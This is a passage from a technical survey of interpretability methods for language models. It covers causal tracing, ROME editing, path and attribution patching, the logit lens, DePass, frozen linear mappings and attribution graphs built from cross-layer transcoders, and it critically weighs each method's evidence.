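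Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs work like a lookup table. In their account, the MLP receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds the subject's stored properties to the stream, and attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one MLP matrix so that the model, for example, gives Paris as the location of the Space Needle. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer for 99.8% of 10,000 statements. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited statements hardly distinguishes their hypothesis from others. They relied more on ROME's ability to apply an edit to new phrasings without changing unrelated facts.

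### Tracing does not show where to edit

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a falsehood at nine different layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

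At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between edit success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because edit success varied little among most layers. On average, edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer except the last. But this also counts against the idea that tracing finds the place to intervene, since edits work at nearly any layer. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits in layers 4–9 still changed them. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets.

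They also tried four other kinds of edit to look for a connection between tracing and edit success. They found one for a single kind, where the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite a noised subject. That task closely copies the tracing experiment, but even there the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing effect.

The result shows that we can't infer which layer to edit from which activation restores a fact. It also invalidates the popular argument that a trace is right because an edit at the traced location worked, since the edit would probably have worked elsewhere too. The tracing measurements may still be correct, because tracing identifies which activations carried information in one run, whereas editing changes weights to produce a new answer. For example, if layer 15 is the source of "Seattle", an edited MLP in layer 20 can still add enough "Paris"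 to outweigh it.

Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so similar success across those layers does not contradict them. Success in layer 1 or layer 25 is harder to reconcile with that conjecture. Tracing is also less precise about location than a single layer number suggests because, as Hase and colleagues point out, in practice one restores several adjacent layers together. They use five in their experiments and ten in one of their illustrations.

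### Choices that change the result

The type of corruption determines what the experiment tests. Noise destroys nearly all the model's information about the subject, including that the Space Needle is a landmark and that it is in America. Restoring an activation could therefore raise the probability of "Seattle" simply by restoring the information that the answer is an American city. If "Space Needle" is instead replaced with "Eiffel Tower", both runs contain a famous tower, and only activations that distinguish Seattle from Paris will have much effect. Swapping words, as with "Dallas" and "Oakland" earlier, also keeps the input normal, unlike adding noise. Meng and colleagues report that their findings held up under different noise settings, which eases concerns about the amount of noise but does less to ease concerns about using noise at all.

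The output measure matters as well. Suppose "Seattle" and "Paris" are the only candidates, so that the probability of "Seattle" depends only on its logit minus the logit of "Paris". In this invented case, restoring one activation raises the difference from −4 to −2:

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | Fraction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | −2 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "Seattle" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

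If a second activation then raises the difference from −2 to 0, it contributes another 0.25 on the logit scale but 0.40 on the probability scale. Both activations raise the logit difference by the same amount, but the second looks four times as important on the probability scale because the model was already closer to switching answers.

The experiment can also be run in reverse, by putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. With the redundant, OR-like routes described earlier, restoring one route can bring back the whole answer, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the answer instead depends on two routes together (an AND), corrupting either one destroys it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. A report that a component "has no effect" therefore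 means little unless the reader knows which way the experimenter patched.

### Following one path

Patching an activation changes everything that later layers compute from it, so it measures the activation's total effect over all routes. Testing whether one attention head influences the answer through a particular later head requires path patching.

The residual stream makes this possible because it is a sum, so one can replace A's contribution to B's input and leave the rest of that input alone:

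$$x_B^{\text{new}} = x_B^{\text{corrupted}} - a^{\text{corrupted}} + a^{\text{clean}}$$

Here *a* is the output of head A and $x_B$ is the vector that B reads. The experimenter computes B's output for this new input while holding all the components between A and B at their corrupted values. The experimenter then inserts that output into the corrupted run and recomputes the later layers. If the answer recovers, information from A reached it through B. The severed experiment on GPT-2 XL used a related idea, blocking the routes through the MLPs to see what effect the other routes had without them.

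Path patching gives a more detailed account than patching single activations, but it takes many more runs. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, but its 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs form about 11,000 pairs in which one component can feed another. Testing each pair takes separate runs for each prompt, and testing longer paths multiplies the number of runs further.

### Estimating many patches at once

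Attribution patching makes large searches affordable by estimating the effect of each patch from a gradient. For an activation *a* and an output measure *m*,

$$\Delta m \approx (a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The term in brackets is the change the patch would make to the activation, and the gradient, taken in the corrupted run, measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in that activation. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass to compute the gradients give an estimate for every activation in the model, whereas exact patching would need a separate run for each.

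The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the patch. In the two-city example, suppose a patch raises the logit difference from −4 to 0. At −4, the probability of "Seattle" rises by only about 0.018 per unit, so the estimated increase over four units is 0.07, while the true increase is 0.48. Measuring the logit difference instead of the probability would avoid this particular error, but nonlinearity in the layers in between can still cause errors. A sensible use of the estimates is to pick candidates for exact patching.

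Adding up the estimated effects of several components also assumes that those effects are independent. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested this by patching pairs of components in GPT-2 Small and subtracting the two separate effects from the joint one. Some pairs of attention heads and some pairs of MLP layers had a joint effect clearly larger than the sum of their separate effects, and others had a smaller one.

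### Searching for sets of components

If components interact, ranking them one at a time can miss the most influential set, but testing every set is impossible. There are about 770 trillion ways to choose 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Yan and colleagues turn the search into a problem that gradient descent can handle by allowing partial patches. Each component *i* gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

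$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar{g}_i) + m_i\, h'_i$$

where $f_i(\bar{g}_i)$ is what the component would compute in the current run and $h'_i$ is its output for an altered prompt. At 0 the component works normally, and at 1 the altered prompt's activation replaces its output.

All the numbers start at 0.5. Gradient descent then adjusts them together to make the effect on the output as large as possible, with a penalty

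$$\lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The first part pushes the numbers towards 0, which keeps the set small. The second part is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each number towards 0 or 1. The penalty grows during the search, so that components drop out gradually. After each pass through the data, the algorithm selects the components above 0.5 and stops once there are few enough.

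Most of the tests used GPT-2 models of five sizes, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For gender bias, a typical prompt was "The technician told the customer that she", and the altered prompt had "he" instead. The score was how much the patch raised the probability of "had completed the repair" (which makes the technician a woman) relative to "could pay with cash" (which makes the customer one). A score of 0.2 means that this ratio rose by 20%.

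For attention heads, the improvement was mostly in speed. The scores below are for patching a tenth of the heads of GPT-2 Medium on a set of 44 such prompts. The time for greedy search covers a longer run, in which it went on until it had chosen 40% of the heads, so stopping at a tenth would take less:

| Search method | Score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the heads with the largest separate effects | 0.191 | 2.8 |
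| Add the best remaining head one at a time (greedy) | 0.208 | 357 |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.203 | 1.6 |

Greedy search still found slightly better sets wherever it was fast enough to finish, and the simple ranking also did better in a few cases. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the simple ranking scored 0.450 against 0.366 with a tenth of the heads.

I would not put much weight on the size of the gains for individual MLP neurons. The bias score reached 6.6 × 10¹¹ in GPT-2 XL. This score is a ratio, and it can only grow that much if the patch has made one of the continuations almost impossible, which looks more like damage to the model than a finding about gender. For factual recall, Yan and colleagues define the score as a fall in probability, which cannot exceed 1, yet they report scores of up to 21,156. These figures must be on some other scale, so at most they support the ranking of the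 search methods.

Different sets of components can also score about equally well. On a second bias dataset, greedy search and gradient descent scored 0.116 and 0.115 with a fifth of GPT-2 Small's heads, but only 64% of the heads chosen by either method were in both sets. The search looks for components that can change the average score over a whole dataset the most, and these may differ from the components that produced a particular answer.

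In another experiment, LLaMA-13B had to complete sums such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", and the search returned eight attention heads and two MLP blocks. A semantic trace would still have to identify which of these components, if any, represents the value of *x*.

### Reading activations as words

One cheap way to put an activation into words is to pretend that the model has finished early. The residual stream has the same size after every layer, so one can apply the unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector as well:

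$$\text{scores at layer } l = W_U \, \text{norm}(h^{(l)})$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation step. This method, called the logit lens, ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer. If "fish" ranks high at layer 15 and "guitar" at layer 20, the model's tentative prediction seems to have changed between those layers.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) uses readings of this kind to explain hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. Of the patching methods discussed here, it targets meaning most directly. The method draws a network of concepts for each layer. In one prompt, the user is in a forest, sees a trunk and asks whether it is an automobile part, and the model answers "Yes". The network for this prompt links "trunk" strongly to "car" and more weakly to "tree", and the link to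 "tree" depends on "forest".

To build the network, the latest version of the method decodes an intermediate state into words from the output vocabulary, keeps the highest-ranking ones as concepts, and then removes evidence from the prompt to see which concepts depend on it. For example, to measure how much "forest" supports "tree", one would replace "forest" in the prompt and draw a strong edge between the two if the score of "tree" fell by a large amount.

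This is an intervention on the prompt, not on an internal state. The edge shows that the word "forest" affected the later reading of "tree". Showing that the model's internal representation of a forest produced its representation of a tree would require patching the first and observing the second. It is also difficult to choose how many concepts to keep. Bhatia and colleagues used the benchmark's correct answers and tempting wrong answers to help set the number, but nobody has these for a new question.

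### Tests on hallucinations

An earlier version of the paper assembled the network from several existing tools and made bolder claims. It scored each network by the share of its total link strength that supports the correct interpretation:

$$\text{DSS} = \frac{\text{strength of correct links}}{\text{strength of all active links}}$$

If the link to "tree" had a strength of 0.2 and the link to "car" 0.6 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.25. Models with lower average scores hallucinated more, with a correlation of −0.863.

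That correlation is strong but much less surprising than it seems, because the score comes from the last layer and computing it requires knowing which interpretation is correct. When associations with the wrong answer dominate in that layer, the model is already about to give the wrong answer. The same correlation at an early layer would be more interesting.

The earlier version also claimed to find a "commitment layer", after which a hallucination is inevitable. In one example with Qwen 3, the concept "money" begins to compete with "river" at layer 15, and the error is final by layer 28. Bhatia and colleagues identified this layer from where the scores settle. One could test the claim by patching a state from a correct run into a layer after 28. Doing this at the very last layer would necessarily change the answer, so "inevitable" can only mean that the model does not correct itself without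 help. Bhatia and colleagues themselves suggest the commitment layer as a target for interventions. Their explanation is that quick associations override the context, but they describe this as a testable hypothesis and say they have not isolated the two pathways causally.

Bhatia and colleagues compared their traces with those of other methods using a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. On Racing Thoughts, a benchmark of questions that require reading a context correctly, their method averaged 0.71 over four small models. Causal path tracing scored 0.59, and choosing the best of several advanced methods each time gave 0.62. On HALoGEN, a broader hallucination benchmark, their method scored 0.79 with Gemma2-9B, compared with 0.59 for sparse autoencoders.

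How much these numbers mean depends on the score, which has two main parts. The first measures whether the explanation cites prompt words with large gradients. The second measures whether the explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion, which is an odd requirement here because, when the model answers incorrectly, a faithful explanation should lead to that incorrect answer.

The score agreed closely with outside judges, with a correlation of 0.92 over 100 explanations. But those judges were five language models, supplemented by a small informal study with people. Their instructions included the prompt, the output and the explanation but none of the activations, so they could judge whether an explanation was plausible but not whether it described what happened inside the model. Checking that would require changing the concepts in the trace and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

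### Are vocabulary words good enough as concepts?

For the Dallas prompt, they might be. "Texas" is both a word and a concept, and if it ranks high in an intermediate state, that is a useful clue about what the model is doing.

Many other concepts have no single word. When a model determines whether "she" refers to the technician or the customer, it presumably represents the answer somewhere, but no vocabulary entry means "the pronoun refers to the technician". Vocabulary entries are also often fragments of words, like the "le" at the end of "Needle", so a concept that takes several tokens to write may show up only as part of its name.

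Ambiguous words are a particular problem for a method that studies ambiguity, because its labels can be ambiguous too. Bhatia and colleagues use a prompt in which someone at a concert sees a bass and the model calls it a fish. A node labelled "bass" would not show which meaning the model is using, so readers have to infer it from the pattern of neighbouring words, such as "fish" or "guitar".

The unembedding matrix is also trained to decode the final layer. An intermediate vector may hold information in a form that later layers still have to convert, so its top-ranked words may be misleading or meaningless. In GPT-2 XL, the states with the strongest early influence on "Seattle" sit on the last token of the subject, where the model is predicting the next word, "is". The top-ranked words there could easily be ones that might follow "Needle", without "Seattle" among them.

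A missing word is weak evidence that the concept is absent. A word that does appear, like a successful probe, doesn't show whether the answer depends on it. Testing that requires patching the state.

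## Can one forward pass be split exactly into contributions?

Patching needs a new run for every question, and the effects it measures may not add up to the output. Other methods use one ordinary forward pass and divide a token's logit into contributions that add up to it exactly. However, these contributions don't always predict what happens when the prompt or an activation changes.

### Splitting the logit by layer

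The last vector in the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. To get the logit of a token *y*, the model divides this vector by a measure of its size, the normalisation factor *r*, and takes the dot product with that token's unembedding vector $w_y$. If we hold *r* at its value for this run, the logit splits in the same way as the vector:

$$\ell_y = \frac{w_y \cdot \text{embedding}}{r} + \sum \frac{w_y \cdot \text{attention output}}{r} + \sum \frac{w_y \cdot \text{MLP output}}{r}$$

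An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so each head has its own share too. We have to fix *r* because removing one part would otherwise rescale the others.

In the Dallas sentence, a split like this might show that a head near the end of the network added 3 to the logit of "Austin", but not where the head's information came from. The head may have copied it from an earlier word, where a middle layer had computed it from a representation of Texas. The Texas vector could have a dot product of almost zero with the unembedding vector for "Austin", and would then get almost no credit in the split, even if the whole answer depended on it. Following the credit further back means dividing each layer's output among its inputs, which is difficult because the layers are not linear.

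### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Freezing removes this difficulty by holding certain quantities at the values they had in one run. Many models use *f*(*x*) = *x* · sigmoid(*x*) as a gate in their MLPs. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and at *x* = 2 it is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. If we treat 0.881 as a constant, the gate multiplies its input by a fixed number, which is a linear operation. Attention becomes linear if we fix the attention weights, and normalisation becomes linear if we fix the divisor.

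Elhage and colleagues had already frozen attention in small models without MLPs. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, extends the idea to complete modern models. Golden writes each operation as *A*(*x*) · *x*, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input itself, and freezes every *A*(*x*) at its value for one prompt $x^*$. The whole network then reduces to one matrix per input token:

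$$y = \sum_i J_i(x^*)\, x_i^*$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token *i*, and *y* is the output embedding, the final vector from which the model computes its logits. Golden finds the matrices by differentiating the model while treating the frozen terms as constants. Ordinary derivatives also include changes in the gates, so they do not reproduce the output. For example, the slope of the gate at *x* = 2 is 1.091, and 1.091 × 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762.

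The linear system reproduced the output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, for models up to Qwen 3 14B. Golden's earlier *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ at two lower precisions. The error shrinks as precision increases, so it evidently comes from rounding. The method requires layers that add no constant terms, and many open models meet this requirement. An eight-token prompt took about 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B.

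The tiny error confirms that the algebra and the code are right, but evidence about meaning has to come from the matrices themselves. Any output can be written as a factor times the input if the factor may depend on the input. For example, we can write 1.762 as 0.881 × 2 no matter what rule produced it.

### Words in the linear system

Golden uses a singular value decomposition to break each matrix into pairs of directions, ranked by strength. Each pair links an input direction to an output direction. For 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average "stable rank" of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A value of 1 would mean that the matrix had only one pair, so these matrices are very simple for their size.

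The directions also translate into words, much as in the logit lens. When Qwen 3 14B continued "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "only", the strongest output directions at its later layers decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway", "exit" and finally "only". For "The fresh bread smelled", one direction in Qwen 3 4B decoded to Chinese words for smelling and fragrance. An advantage over the logit lens is that each matrix belongs to one prompt token, so it connects that token to the words it promotes.

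Some of Golden's interpretation is generous, though. Golden left out the early layers because their words were unintelligible, and the later lists for the bridge sentence also include "Saddam", "Elvis" and "airlines". Golden describes the place names in the last layer as locations with notable bridges, but they are Kuwait, the Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa. The lists are so varied that a reader can find a theme in many of them.

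In a pilot experiment, Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into a later layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B placed the bridge on a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as confirmation that the matrices capture meaning. The matrices do carry something about the bridge from one prompt to another, but the evidence is one example from each of three models.

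### Carrying the parts forward: DePass

Golden's matrices connect the prompt to the output. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, describe a more flexible method that can start from tokens, attention heads, neurons or chosen directions. It divides the vectors into parts and carries the parts through the network separately:

1. At the starting layer, DePass writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts. To trace prompt tokens, it creates one part per token. The "Dallas" part begins as the embedding of "Dallas" at that word's position and as zero everywhere else.
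2. Normalisation divides every part by the same factor, which comes from the full vector.
3. Attention uses the original weights to copy each part between positions. If a head at "is" attends to "Dallas", some of the "Dallas" part moves to "is".
4. In the MLP, each neuron keeps its original activation, and DePass shares its output among the parts. The share depends on the dot product of each part with the neuron's input direction, so parts that push harder on the neuron get more.
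5. At the end, the dot product of each part with a token's unembedding vector gives its contribution to the logit.

The sharing rule in step 4 is a softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. If $f_k$ is the input direction of neuron *k* and $x_m$ is part *m*, the share of part *m* is

$$\alpha_{m,k} = \frac{e^{f_k \cdot x_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{f_k \cdot x_{m'}}}$$

The shares add up to 1, so the parts still add up to the original vector after every layer.

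A word's contribution to a single logit can include support that the word also gives to many other tokens. For "The capital of France is", DePass attributes 8.94 of the logit of "Paris" to "capital" and 5.06 to "France". For the alternative continuation "known", it attributes 6.00 to "capital" and 1.80 to "France". The difference between the two logits determines how much more likely "Paris" is than "known", and "France" contributes more to that difference (3.26) than "capital" does (2.94).

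### How DePass performed in tests

Hong and colleagues tested the token scores by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and running the model again. On factual prompts with Llama-2-7B, deleting the top 10% lowered the correct answer's probability by 80.8% on average. Deleting the tokens ranked highest by DePass did more damage than deleting those ranked highest by gradient and attention methods. When the researchers instead kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods performed similarly, with attention methods slightly ahead.

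A second test traced a direction inside the model back to the prompt. Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a question and used a probe to detect "untruthful" activations. An existing method, TACS, masks the words at which the probe detects untruthfulness. DePass instead finds the words that contributed most to those readings, which may stand earlier in the prompt, and masks the same number. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

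| Model and benchmark | Question only | False statement added | TACS masking | DePass masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better in ten of the twelve comparisons, all except the two Qwen2 rows in the table. Because the model runs again without the masked words, these results are good evidence that DePass often finds the words responsible. They don't test whether the scores are the right size.

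DePass can trace features from sparse autoencoders in the same way. In one example sentence, a feature for climate change had an activation of 15.7 at the word "change". DePass attributed 16.5 of this to the preceding word "climate" and a small negative amount overall to the rest of the sentence.

Hong and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring attention heads and neurons. Accuracy fell more sharply than when they chose components by a gradient score or by the size of their activations. The method was also faster than removing neurons one at a time, taking 7 seconds instead of 321 to score the 11,008 neurons of one layer in Llama-2-7B.

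Hong and colleagues also split the vectors at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B into two parts, one that a classifier used to identify the prompt's language and the remainder. They asked the model in English, French and German for the native language of the mathematician Thomas Stieltjes. The remainder decoded to words such as "Dutch" and "Holland" in all three cases, while the language part gave words such as "the", "de" and "nicht". In a similar test on Qwen2-7B, the correct answer, "Minneapolis", ranked first for the French and German prompts but was not among the top five words for the English one.

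### An exact sum can predict the wrong change

Suppose we lower the gate's input from 2 to 1. The frozen account still multiplies by 0.881, so it predicts an output of 0.881. The true output is 1 × sigmoid(1) = 0.731, because the gate closes a little as its input falls. The frozen account, which was exact at *x* = 2, is now about 20% too high. The ordinary slope predicts 0.671, which is closer, even though it could not reproduce the output at *x* = 2.

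The error also affects how much credit each feature gets. Suppose the 2 is the sum of two features, each contributing 1. The frozen account credits each feature with 0.881, and these credits add up to the correct output of 1.762. But removing either feature lowers the output from 1.762 to 0.731, a fall of 1.031 rather than 0.881.

Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only at the exact input and change greatly a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. That answers the concern about tiny changes to the input. However, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland", or Texas with California inside the network, also moves the model to a different point, where the original matrices may not be accurate.

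Freezing attention leaves out the causes of the attention weights themselves. In the Dallas sentence, the word "capital" might make a head attend to "Dallas". DePass would credit "Dallas" for what the head copied but give "capital" no credit for directing the head there. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Each attention weight depends on two vectors, so splitting each vector into 100 parts would give 10,000 combinations to account for. Attribution graphs, which link features to one another, usually freeze attention as well.

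An attribution can therefore add up exactly and still fail the definition of faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues use, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of interventions. Exact splits by named concepts, in models built to produce them, can fail it too.

### Frozen scores against real patches

One set of results suggests that freezing can give useful predictions in practice. Relevance propagation is an older family of methods that starts with the output and passes credit backwards through the layers, using rules that try to keep the total constant. Its usual rules for transformers treat attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates as constants. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with the resulting coefficients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as taking gradients through a replacement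 model that has the same forward pass but a different backward pass.

Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with actual patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the frozen coefficients correlated at 0.956 with the patching results, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The frozen coefficients also did better in the other seven models tested, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

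Gradients can therefore be much less reliable across a deep network, even though the slope made the better prediction for a single gate. But the comparison covers one narrow task, and a high correlation shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects. The estimates could still be consistently too large or too small.

Contributions that add up exactly do not necessarily give the best ranking of tokens either. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its method with DePass on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing tokens from factual prompts, reading-comprehension questions and film reviews, and reports higher faithfulness for its own method on all three.

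### Different splits of the same pass

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, and three words push on it with strengths of 3, 1 and −1. Hong and colleagues tested three rules for sharing out a neuron's output, which would give:

| Sharing rule | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (used in DePass) | 2.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| In proportion to the push | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Subtract the lowest push, then share in proportion | 2 | 1 | 0 |

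Each row adds up to 3. The softmax assigns the third word a small positive share, even though that word lowered the activation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax is a heuristic, and chose it because it ranked tokens best. Deleting the top 10% of tokens lowered the answer's probability by 80.8% with the softmax, 59.4% with the second rule and 64.8% with the third.

Even with the rule fixed, the result depends on how we group the parts. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", DePass gives 6.16 to the fragment "Catal" and 1.27 to "onia", for a total of 7.43. If DePass treats "Catalonia" as one part from the start, the word gets 6.38 and the other words get slightly more than before.

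Modern MLPs raise the same problem as *y* = *a* × *b* when they multiply a gate by a second signal. Golden freezes the gate, which attributes the whole product to the second signal. A common rule in relevance propagation attributes half to each. If the gate is 2 and the signal is 3, freezing the gate attributes all 6 to the signal, while the half-and-half rule attributes 3 to each.

These methods are deterministic in the sense that they give identical results on every run once rounding is controlled. Golden's linear system and DePass are also exact, meaning that their contributions add up to the output. None of the methods gives a unique trace, because the arithmetic permits many splits. Hong and colleagues therefore had to delete tokens and rerun the model to choose among the splits.

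## How do attribution graphs link concepts in the prompt to the answer?

An exact split of a logit among neurons and attention heads can be hard to interpret, because these parts often have no clear meaning. Attribution graphs instead attribute the logit to features, which a second network learns from the model's activations. Freezing parts of the model's computation makes the connections between features linear for a single prompt. For the Dallas sentence, the graph shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", which researchers can test by editing the original model.

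### Learning the features

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier turn an activation vector *x* into a long list of feature activations *f* and rebuild the vector from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder matrix determines which direction each feature responds to, and the decoder matrix determines which direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. In a common version, training minimises

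$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises the total activation, with λ setting the balance.

In the triangle of three features described earlier, two different sets of strengths gave the same vector. Their total activations are 2 and 5, so the penalty favours the set with the total of 2. Researchers expect sparse features to be interpretable because a piece of text involves only a few concepts, so the shortest description of an activation should be a list of those concepts. But the loss measures only sparsity and accuracy, so a set of features that nobody can interpret would score just as well if it were equally sparse and accurate.

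A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but not the computation that leads from one point to the next. To connect a feature before an MLP to a feature after it, we would have to trace through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output *y* from its input. Its loss has the same form as the autoencoder's, with the error $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$ in place of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. The transcoder can then replace the MLP, and its features become steps in the computation.

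With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept can turn up many times in a row. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* reports a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder shortens such chains by letting a feature read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

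Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss is

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

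The tanh function rises quickly from 0 and levels off at 1. If the quantity inside it is 3, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.995, and doubling the quantity to 6 adds only 0.005. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features and hardly depends on how strong they are. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

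The shorter paths may misrepresent how the model works. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version lacks this loop, which may also exist in the original model.

### A stand-in that matches one prompt

Anthropic's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

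*Circuit Tracing* replaces all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions and calls the result a replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half the test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. Even so, a replacement model that often gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer, and small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

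To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model in two steps:

1. At every layer and token position, they compute the error $y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$ and add it back as a constant.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run.

The activations and logits now match the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up any difference. If an MLP output has a value of 10 in some direction and the features account for 8, the error term supplies the missing 2. If the features were completely useless, the error terms would supply everything and the match would still be exact.

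### Drawing the edges

The graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and candidate output token. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight that holds for this prompt only:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell \to t}\, u_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ per unit of activation, and $u_t$ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix *J* carries the added vector from the source's token position to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. *J* includes the attention weights, so *w* changes from prompt to prompt. One backward pass per target gives all the edges into it.

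The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25, and an error term contributes 0.5. The edges are then 2, 0.5 and 0.5, for a total of 3. If the threshold is 1.5, the "Texas" feature has an activation of 3. Removing the "Dallas" feature lowers the total to 1, which is below the threshold, so the "Texas" activation drops from 3 to 0, more than the 2 that the "Dallas" edge contributed.

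The edges are therefore exact sums, given the features and the frozen parts. The features come from a training process that leaves errors, and another run might have found different features. Freezing also has the limits described earlier.

### Pruning and naming

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If *A* is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

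$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose "say Austin" provides half the input to the "Austin" logit, and "Texas" provides 40% of the input to "say Austin". That path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If "Texas" also provides 10% of the logit's input directly, its influence rises to 0.3. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can have as much influence as one that supports it.

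By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. The number of nodes typically falls by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, *Circuit Tracing* gives these results at different settings:

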